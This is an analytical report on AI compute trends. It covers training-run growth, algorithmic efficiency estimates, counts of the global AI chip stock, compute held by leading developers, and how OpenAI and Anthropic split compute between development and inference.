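Developers have published very little that would show how fast training compute is growing. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Much of the evidence since early 2025 consists of remarks and guesses. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, that implies between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

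Errors in recent estimates matter much less for a long trend than for a short one. If estimates were accurate in 2020 but are four times too high today, growth of about 4× a year over those six years would look like 5× a year. Over two years, the same error would make growth of 2.5× a year look like 5×. The long trend is therefore fairly secure, but it is weak evidence of the present rate.

The best model is not always the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5, for example, probably took less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. As an illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a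 model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training data and time than it had.

Competition put OpenAI under time pressure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. Scaling up post-training on a smaller model was a quicker way to catch up.

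Training compute generally grew more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones in this period. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training would soon become a larger part of the total, and in September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it did. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer calculated from that pattern that GPT-5 should have needed 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra reached about that level a year after GPT-5.

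Anthropic's models are evidence to the contrary. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick's note, reposted in Willison 2025). Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP. This hardly changes the trend for the largest runs, because models below that level were mostly too small to be in the top five. But it makes the trend a poor guide to how much compute a leading developer needs for one model. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not apply to them.

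The number of large models offers another test. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming that the compute of the largest run would keep growing 4.6× a year. Its conservative scenario gave 10 models and its aggressive scenario gave 80. That date is weeks away, but too many models lack compute estimates for a reliable count. Kaplan's disclosure makes a total at the lower end more likely, because several Claude models that outsiders would have counted used less than 10^26 FLOP.

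Nesov's guess about Anthropic's next large model also suggests slower growth. According to 机器之心, the company has postponed the model's pretraining by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that the run, now due in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP, though in faster 8-bit arithmetic. His new figure is only 1.6 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

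The best-supported growth rate for the whole period since 2020 is still 5× a year. For the largest runs over the next few years, 3× to 4× a year seems a better central assumption, given the recent record holders and the limit on run length. Until runs stop getting longer, the capacity needed for one run would grow more slowly than the compute used in it.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from each FLOP. Researchers usually measure this by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that halves the required compute doubles efficiency. As Epoch AI explains, the same improvement also lets a developer reach a higher level of capability with the compute it already has.

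*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law in its original form would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

Language models have improved faster, but measuring the rate is difficult because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability for 179 models. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

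C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama, which were trained with the same method but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. The calculated b for leading models rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

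The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on k, which comes from only three generations of Llama with four models each. Llama 2 alone would give 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone 20×. Across all three, the range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 result differed so much, and they trust it less than the others.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Algorithms account for about 0.3 of that, slightly more than half, and extra compute for most of the rest. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI had attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale. Kaplan thinks algorithms play an even larger role than Ho and colleagues estimate, and that they have dominated recent progress. He can see Anthropic's unpublished training runs, but his view may partly reflect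 how one unusually efficient company works.

机器之心 reports that the evaluation organisation METR found OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but benchmark gains had not sped up nearly as much. An efficiency rate based on loss would therefore be much higher than one based on benchmarks.

Greater efficiency can reduce the compute that developers use. A company that only wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one, which is also cheaper to run. Nesov estimates that methods introduced in 2026 let developers reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as he supposes, Anthropic could now reach the same level with about 10^26 FLOP.

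Faster algorithmic progress also makes long training runs less attractive. Epoch AI's run-length calculation assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year; using the sixfold estimate instead shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 5.7. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects algorithms to improve faster still as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

But developers mostly compete to build the best model, and a company that uses an efficiency gain to save money may fall behind one that keeps its compute constant or increases it. In the equation Ho and colleagues use, better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged. Doubling compute then adds as much capability as before, so a developer that found scaling up worthwhile last year has just as much reason to do it this year. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

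Some improvements may even strengthen the case for larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run, such as one worth a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 in its example. It cites a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes most of the apparent progress in pretraining to a few such methods. If that is right, k rises over time, the developers with the largest runs gain the most from new algorithms, and small experiments can miss much of a method's value.

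## Counting the world's AI chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, far more than the largest known training run needs. A forecast of how many more chips the world will need starts from the size of this stock, its growth rate and who uses it.

### Counting chips from sales

Most chipmakers do not publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of total capacity. To estimate Nvidia's chip sales, it starts with the revenue the company reports each quarter for AI processors and servers, which totaled $102 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, up from $39 billion the year before. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price.

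An estimate of how many chips Nvidia has sold depends as much on the assumed price as on the revenue. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives). At $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it is 5 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, which suggests the lower price but also the lower count. Epoch AI assumes prices that fall from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and estimates 4.3 million chips.

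The match is worse for Blackwell, the next generation. Huang reported 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the shortfall is a little over a million H100e, or about 6 percent of the world total.

There is less evidence about other chips. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, reports its revenue from AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium rely mainly on the company's own statement of how many Trainium2 chips it has deployed, and those for Huawei's chips rely mainly on outside analysts. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for sales, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

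The count doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while sales grow so fast. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times that added in 2024. Those two figures imply that all the chips sold before 2024 add up to less than 2 million H100e. Retiring all of them would lower the end-of-2025 total by less than a tenth.

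### Chips sold and chips running

A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers the hardware, before the buyer installs it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. The delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia often delivers to a server manufacturer first.

Epoch AI estimates the stock of running chips from what chipmakers had sold one or two quarters earlier. By this method, 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 assuming a one-quarter lag, or 12 million assuming two quarters.

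A gap this large does not by itself show that buyers have too many chips. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, a one-quarter installation lag always leaves about 20 percent of all the capacity ever sold uninstalled, and a two-quarter lag leaves 37 percent. Technical faults can temporarily widen the gap, as in early 2025, when overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months. Epoch AI argues that a lasting bottleneck would eventually cut sales, since few customers can afford to keep buying chips they cannot install. But customers can keep buying for a year or so to secure supply, so high sales are only weak evidence that the most recent chips have been installed.

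Using one typical lag for all chips can also make the estimate too low. Suppose two-thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold and the rest start immediately. The typical lag is then a year, so the estimate for the end of 2025 would be the 6.7 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024. The true figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the 13.3 million H100e sold during 2025 would also be running.

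### Why the stock cannot keep tripling

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about 6×. These are growth rates for new capacity. Total capacity can grow at a different rate for a few years, but not indefinitely.

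If S is the stock at the start of a year and A is the capacity added during the year, the stock grows by a factor of:

1 + A/S

In 2025, S was about 6.7 million H100e and A about 13.3 million, so A/S was 2 and the stock tripled. If additions then grow 2.5× while the stock they add to has grown 3×, A/S falls to 1.67 and the stock grows only 2.67×. The ratio keeps falling until it reaches 1.5, at which point the stock and its additions both grow 2.5× a year. The table continues the arithmetic with additions growing at a constant 2.5×:

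| Year | Added (million H100e) | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |

Epoch AI had earlier found that the stock grew 3.3× a year from 2022. Extending that rate from the end of 2025 gives about 720 million H100e for the end of 2028, more than twice the figure in the table.

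For the stock to keep tripling each year, annual additions would have to triple too. Capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies has been growing about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. Together, these give growth of 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the measured growth in additions. If chips kept improving at the same rate, spending would have to double every year for additions to triple. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

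Epoch AI sees some sign that growth in additions has slowed since 2024, but the effect is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### An estimate for late 2026

The total of 20 million H100e is almost a year old, but later growth figures allow a rough update. Chipmakers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, based on company totals in *Ranked*, Voronoi's chart of AI chip suppliers. Nvidia sold 2.96 million of these and Google 976,000, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei well behind. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5× a year, chipmakers sold about 22 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the stock to about 42 million at the end of September.

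Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6× over a year. Applying that growth to the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 also gives about 42 million. The growth figures are therefore consistent, but both calculations depend on Epoch AI's sales data, so an error in that data would affect both.

Sales from one company can be much less smooth. Somala and You (2026) found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Their total computing power was equal to 2 million H100e, double that of the previous quarter's shipments. The number of chips rose only 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPU models.

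On the same assumptions, the stock will reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 33 to 42 million running.

### Converting OpenAI's power into chips

Sales figures show how many chips exist but not which developers use them. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies like these.

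OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI has to estimate which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that older chips stay in the fleet and that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, after an installation lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

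| Year end | Power (GW) | Estimated capacity (H100e) | H100e per added megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | 700 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1,045 |

The last column rises as OpenAI moves from A100s, which made up part of the 2023 fleet, to H100s (about 690 H100e per megawatt) and GB200s (about 1,210). The 2025 figure roughly matches a mix in which Blackwell chips draw two-thirds of the new power and Hoppers the rest. A longer installation lag would mean fewer Blackwells and a lower total.

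The definition of power makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI gives 90 percent odds that OpenAI meant IT power, the usual measure in the industry. If OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities, including cooling, the published figure is 1.1 to 1.7 times the power of its computing hardware. The total for 2025 could then be as low as about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, which accounts for this ambiguity, rounding and uncertainty about server power, runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

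OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate of its computing capacity from power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by an hourly price would give average capacity for the year, which understates capacity in December because the fleet was growing. If spending rose smoothly, it reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of 2025. At about $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for 1.64 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's central estimate from spending and 6 percent below its estimate from power.

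The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. OpenAI's growth is therefore less certain than its size. Its capacity grew 4.5× in 2025 based on power but only 3.2× based on spending, which is barely faster than the world's stock grew. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because OpenAI published them directly, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

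### The five largest developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five leading developers. The table adds its median estimates for a year earlier, which are rougher:

| Developer | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
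| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two data centers near Memphis that its parent company, SpaceX, has described in detail. Epoch AI's documentation has a slightly higher estimate of 635,000 H100e, which allows for the chance that part of a new cluster was already running in December.

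The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. This may be because its capacity arrived late in the year or because its chips are cheaper. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had an estimated 470,000 H100e by late 2025, so a total near a million across all sites is plausible despite the low spending.

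The hard part of estimating Google DeepMind's compute is dividing up Google's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that 35 percent of that half ran DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and that DeepMind used 57 percent of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46 percent of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100e. The 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesswork, so we can't tell from this estimate whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute.

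Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory used about half of the company's running chips, while the rest mostly ran the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that share includes spending unrelated to AI. If the core business received 51 percent of the total, and 30 percent of the total was non-AI spending that all fell within that share, recommendation systems got 21 percent of the total, or only 30 percent of the spending on AI.

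### Models that run on partners' clouds

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is also affected by what each total covers. Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's probably leaves out the chips they use to run OpenAI's models.

These chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The company reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million that year as their share of revenue. If the partners kept 20 to 40 percent of what customers paid, they sold roughly $1 billion of Claude, or between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Serving these customers took a much smaller share of Anthropic's compute, because research and training used most of it.

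The omitted chips at Microsoft may equal up to 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total to almost 2.2 million H100e, while leaving out the equivalent chips would lower Anthropic's to about 1.1 million. OpenAI would then have twice Anthropic's capacity, compared with about 1.5 times in the table. For a forecast of how many chips the world needs, it doesn't matter which company these chips are assigned to, as long as they are counted once.

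### Who uses the rest

The five developers used about 40 percent of the world's running compute if the lag was one quarter and 48 percent if it was two, with the same lag applied to Google's and Meta's chips as to the world's. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half therefore holds, though narrowly with the longer lag. Dividing the sum of the five medians, about 6.1 million H100e, by the running stock gives 38 and 51 percent instead, but this doesn't account for the fact that a longer lag also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, since fewer of their own chips were running. The five upper limits in the table add up to 8.8 million H100e, which would be more than half with either lag, but it is unlikely that all five estimates are too low by that much.

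Assuming a lag of one quarter, almost 10 million H100e were running for other users. About 3 million of these were at Google and Meta, outside their AI laboratories. Google rented some of them to cloud customers, including Anthropic, so the table already includes a small part. The rest of the 3 million ran recommendation systems and products such as translation and maps.

China accounts for about another 1.6 million if its share of the running stock matches its roughly 10 percent share of all compute since 2022 in Epoch AI's count. None of the five developers is Chinese.

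That leaves around 5 million H100e that are harder to trace. Smaller language model developers use some of them, as do companies that run open-weight models or generate images and video. Others go to robotics and biology. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models, and little is known about how much compute this takes. A forecast that covers only chatbots and agents would miss much of this demand.

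### A growing share for the leading developers

The five developers' combined capacity grew about 4.2× in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept expanding quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure, according to testimony by Greg Brockman, the company's president.

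If both companies quadruple their capacity in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, they will end the year with about 12 million H100e. That would be 28 to 36 percent of the running stock estimated above, up from 18 to 24 percent a year earlier.

Some of this growth is capacity that comes from other developers. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The deal increased Anthropic's capacity immediately but added no chips to the world's stock. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, because SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time.

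The two leaders' compute can grow faster than the world's total only while their share has room to rise. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the supply of chips.

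## Dividing compute between development and inference

OpenAI and Anthropic used roughly a fifth of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. They are also the easiest large developers to study for how they split compute between making models and serving them, because of leaks, audited accounts and Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. People quote figures for the whole industry more often, but those figures are based on much weaker evidence.

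### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so inference made up 26 percent of the total. The development figure is based on press reports that put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only part of that year's research spending. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled it to $2 billion. If OpenAI spread it over three years, the inference share was 23 percent.

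These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They fit the company's revenue of about $3.7 billion, since spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of around 50 percent, which Epoch AI finds plausible. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* later revealed audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In those accounts, the cost of revenue (the cost of providing what OpenAI sold) was $2.65 billion for 2024. Even if all of that was inference compute, inference's share was only 35 percent.

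Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between development and inference. A calculation about the GPT-5 period gives a similar result. Assuming that inference spending followed revenue through the year, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute from August to December, against revenue of $6 billion. At the same ratio, the full year's revenue of $13.07 billion implies about $8.7 billion of inference spending, or 53 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. This is weak confirmation, because it also starts from public estimates of OpenAI's inference spending.

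The audited accounts suggest a lower share for inference. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and it spent $19.18 billion on research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, TechSpot reports. About 81 percent of the cost of revenue also went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $6.1 billion, which brings the payments to Microsoft to $16.7 billion, close to the reported cloud spending. If all of that money was for compute, inference took about 36 percent of it.

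Some of the gap may come from accounting, since a company can record the cost of serving people who don't pay as marketing instead of cost of revenue. About $2.6 billion of such spending would bring the audited figure up to Epoch AI's. OpenAI also bought compute from suppliers other than Microsoft, and the accounts don't show what it used that compute for. A range of 35 to 55 percent covers the evidence for 2025, with an even split towards the top.

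Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and all of that compute is inference. Counting it would raise OpenAI's inference share from 50 to 60 percent, using the upper estimate that it equals a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received none of the revenue from this service since a renegotiation in April 2026. That weakens the case for counting the chips as OpenAI's.

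### Most development compute goes to experiments

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs that produced OpenAI's released models made up 9.6 percent of its development spending in 2024, or about $480 million. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The estimate covers models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, since developers pay for a training run some months before the release. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of them. If the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price were all at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, it would have cost about $1.2 billion. That is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact estimate of GPT-4.5's cost.

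Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2 percent, which is slightly too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

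Companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share isn't. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

On these figures, development spending is between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. The multiple is smaller in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If final runs get twice as many FLOP per dollar as other research, their share at OpenAI rises from 9.6 percent of spending to 17.5 percent of FLOP. The spending multiple is better for estimating the number of chips used in development from the compute of one large run, because it includes the cost of idle chips.

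### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, which puts inference at about 40 percent of the total. The development figure is what The Information reported as the cost of training models. The inference figure is calculated from the reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A 40 percent margin on $4.5 billion of revenue implies a cost of $2.7 billion.

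Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative because it knows the accounts only second-hand. The figures were also projections, though the year was nearly over. But only a large error would overturn the conclusion that development cost more than inference. For the two to have cost the same, Anthropic's gross margin would have had to be 9 percent.

MiniMax and Z.ai split their compute spending much less evenly, with most of it going to research. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference compute and $142 million on research compute, an inference share of 21 percent. Z.ai's inference share was 5 percent in the first half of the year. Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on research compute, while Anthropic spent slightly less than its revenue. A developer has to build a model before it can sell anything, so its inference share starts near zero and rises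 as sales grow relative to research spending.

### What Anthropic's filings reveal about 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares to the public, and an amendment on November 2 gave the first official totals. The expense that matters here is "compute and infrastructure". It reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, adds $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Subtraction and the ratios in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, fill in the other quarters:

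| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | about 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

The total for 2025 is about $7.3 billion, 8 percent above the $6.8 billion that The Information reported, so the leaked figures look fairly reliable.

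The expense covers both development and inference, so the last column does not measure the cost of serving customers, as Sacra also notes. Anthropic calls the ratio "compute efficiency". It rises if revenue grows faster than research spending, even when each answer costs the same to produce.

The ratio does tie the inference share to one other unknown. If m is the fraction of revenue left after paying for inference compute, then:

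inference share = (1 − m) × revenue ÷ compute expense

| Margin over inference compute (m) | Inference share, Q2 2026 | Inference share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 69% |
| 70% | 62% | 52% |
| 80% | 42% | 34% |

Anthropic's margin in the second quarter of 2026 can't have been 40 percent, as it was in 2025, because inference would then have cost $6.9 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all compute. Serving costs must therefore have fallen sharply relative to revenue. In the third quarter, the inference share was above the 2025 level if the margin was below 77 percent, and above half if the margin was below 71 percent. Both margins are plausible for a software business, so the filings' totals aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic's inference share rose.

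The third-quarter dollar figures may also misrepresent how Anthropic divided its computing capacity, because half of the quarter's expense, $5.0 billion, was for compute rented at short notice and at much higher prices than under its long contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic used all of this capacity for customers, paid twice the long-contract price for it, and used everything else for development, inference would take 51 percent of the money but only 34 percent of the computing capacity.

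Price cuts also lowered the ratio of revenue to compute. Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back gives a ratio of 1.78 for the third quarter, so most of the fall from 2.08 came from the compute bill.

### Inference in form, development in purpose

The figures so far classify compute by purpose, so they count rollouts, synthetic data generation and employees' use of agents as development. All three are technically inference, though, because the chips generate tokens just as they do for a customer.

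Suppose a developer has a million H100e and uses half of them to serve customers. Of the rest, 150,000 generate rollouts, 50,000 write synthetic data, 50,000 run agents for employees, and 250,000 train models or test them in other ways. The inference share then depends on how much of this work an analyst includes:

| Counted as inference | Capacity (H100e) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 500,000 | 50% |
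| Customers and employees' agents | 550,000 | 55% |
| The above and synthetic data | 600,000 | 60% |
| The above and rollouts | 750,000 | 75% |

In general, if s is the share by purpose and f is the fraction of development compute that only generates tokens, the share by form is:

s + (1 − s) × f

If compute is split evenly between development and inference by purpose, then f, the share of development compute spent on inference, only has to be one third for inference to reach two thirds of the total by form. Two analysts could therefore correctly report inference shares of 50 and 67 percent for the same company in the same year, if one classifies compute by purpose and the other by form.

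The choice also affects the trend. Suppose the developer doubles its fleet the next year and still uses half of it for customers, but now has 700,000 H100e generating rollouts, synthetic data and code. The inference share stays at 50 percent when counted by purpose but rises from 75 to 85 percent when counted by form.

Nobody outside the AI laboratories knows f with any precision, and its value also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or chip time. In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts takes about a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every rollout. But if chips reach 5 percent of their peak speed in generation and 30 percent in training, generation takes two thirds of the chip time.

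A request can also be inference for the seller and development for the buyer. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, apparently to use the answers as synthetic training data for its own models. Legitimate customers also use rented models to test or improve their own, on a smaller scale. In a world total, it is simplest to count all such requests as inference, as the company running the chips would, because nobody can sort billions of requests by motive.

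Classifying compute by purpose works better than classifying it by form for forecasting how many chips the world needs. Demand from users and agents determines how many chips must serve customers, while research plans and budgets determine how many a developer uses for rollouts. Classifying by form can also lead a forecaster to count rollouts twice, because they appear in both the inference share and the development budget. Measuring customer demand in tokens and adding a development budget that includes rollouts avoids this. Classifying by form is useful for deciding which kind of chip to build, because rollouts and customer requests both need fast memory.

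### Why industry figures disagree

The best-known estimate for the industry is that inference took a third of AI compute in 2023 and would take two thirds in 2026. It spread mostly through a forecast the consultancy Deloitte published in late 2025, which put the share for 2025 at half. The two-thirds figure was a prediction, though people often repeat it as a measurement.

Other analysts give different dates for when inference overtakes training. The research firm Futurum found that spending on inference passed spending on training in 2025. McKinsey expects inference to overtake training by 2030, and ABI Research by 2033. The firms must be describing different quantities, unless some of them are badly wrong.

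The choice of unit alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose a company serves users on 100,000 H100s and does its research on 50,000 GB200s. The chips' power and speed in the table come from Epoch AI. The other assumptions are invented: an H100 costs $2 an hour and a GB200 $4, and the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed in inference and 30 percent in research.

| Unit | Inference | Development | Inference share |
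|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 50,000 | 67% |
| IT power | 145 MW | 105 MW | 58% |
| Rental cost per hour | $200,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Capacity in H100e | 100,000 | 126,500 | 44% |
| Share of operations done | | | 21% |

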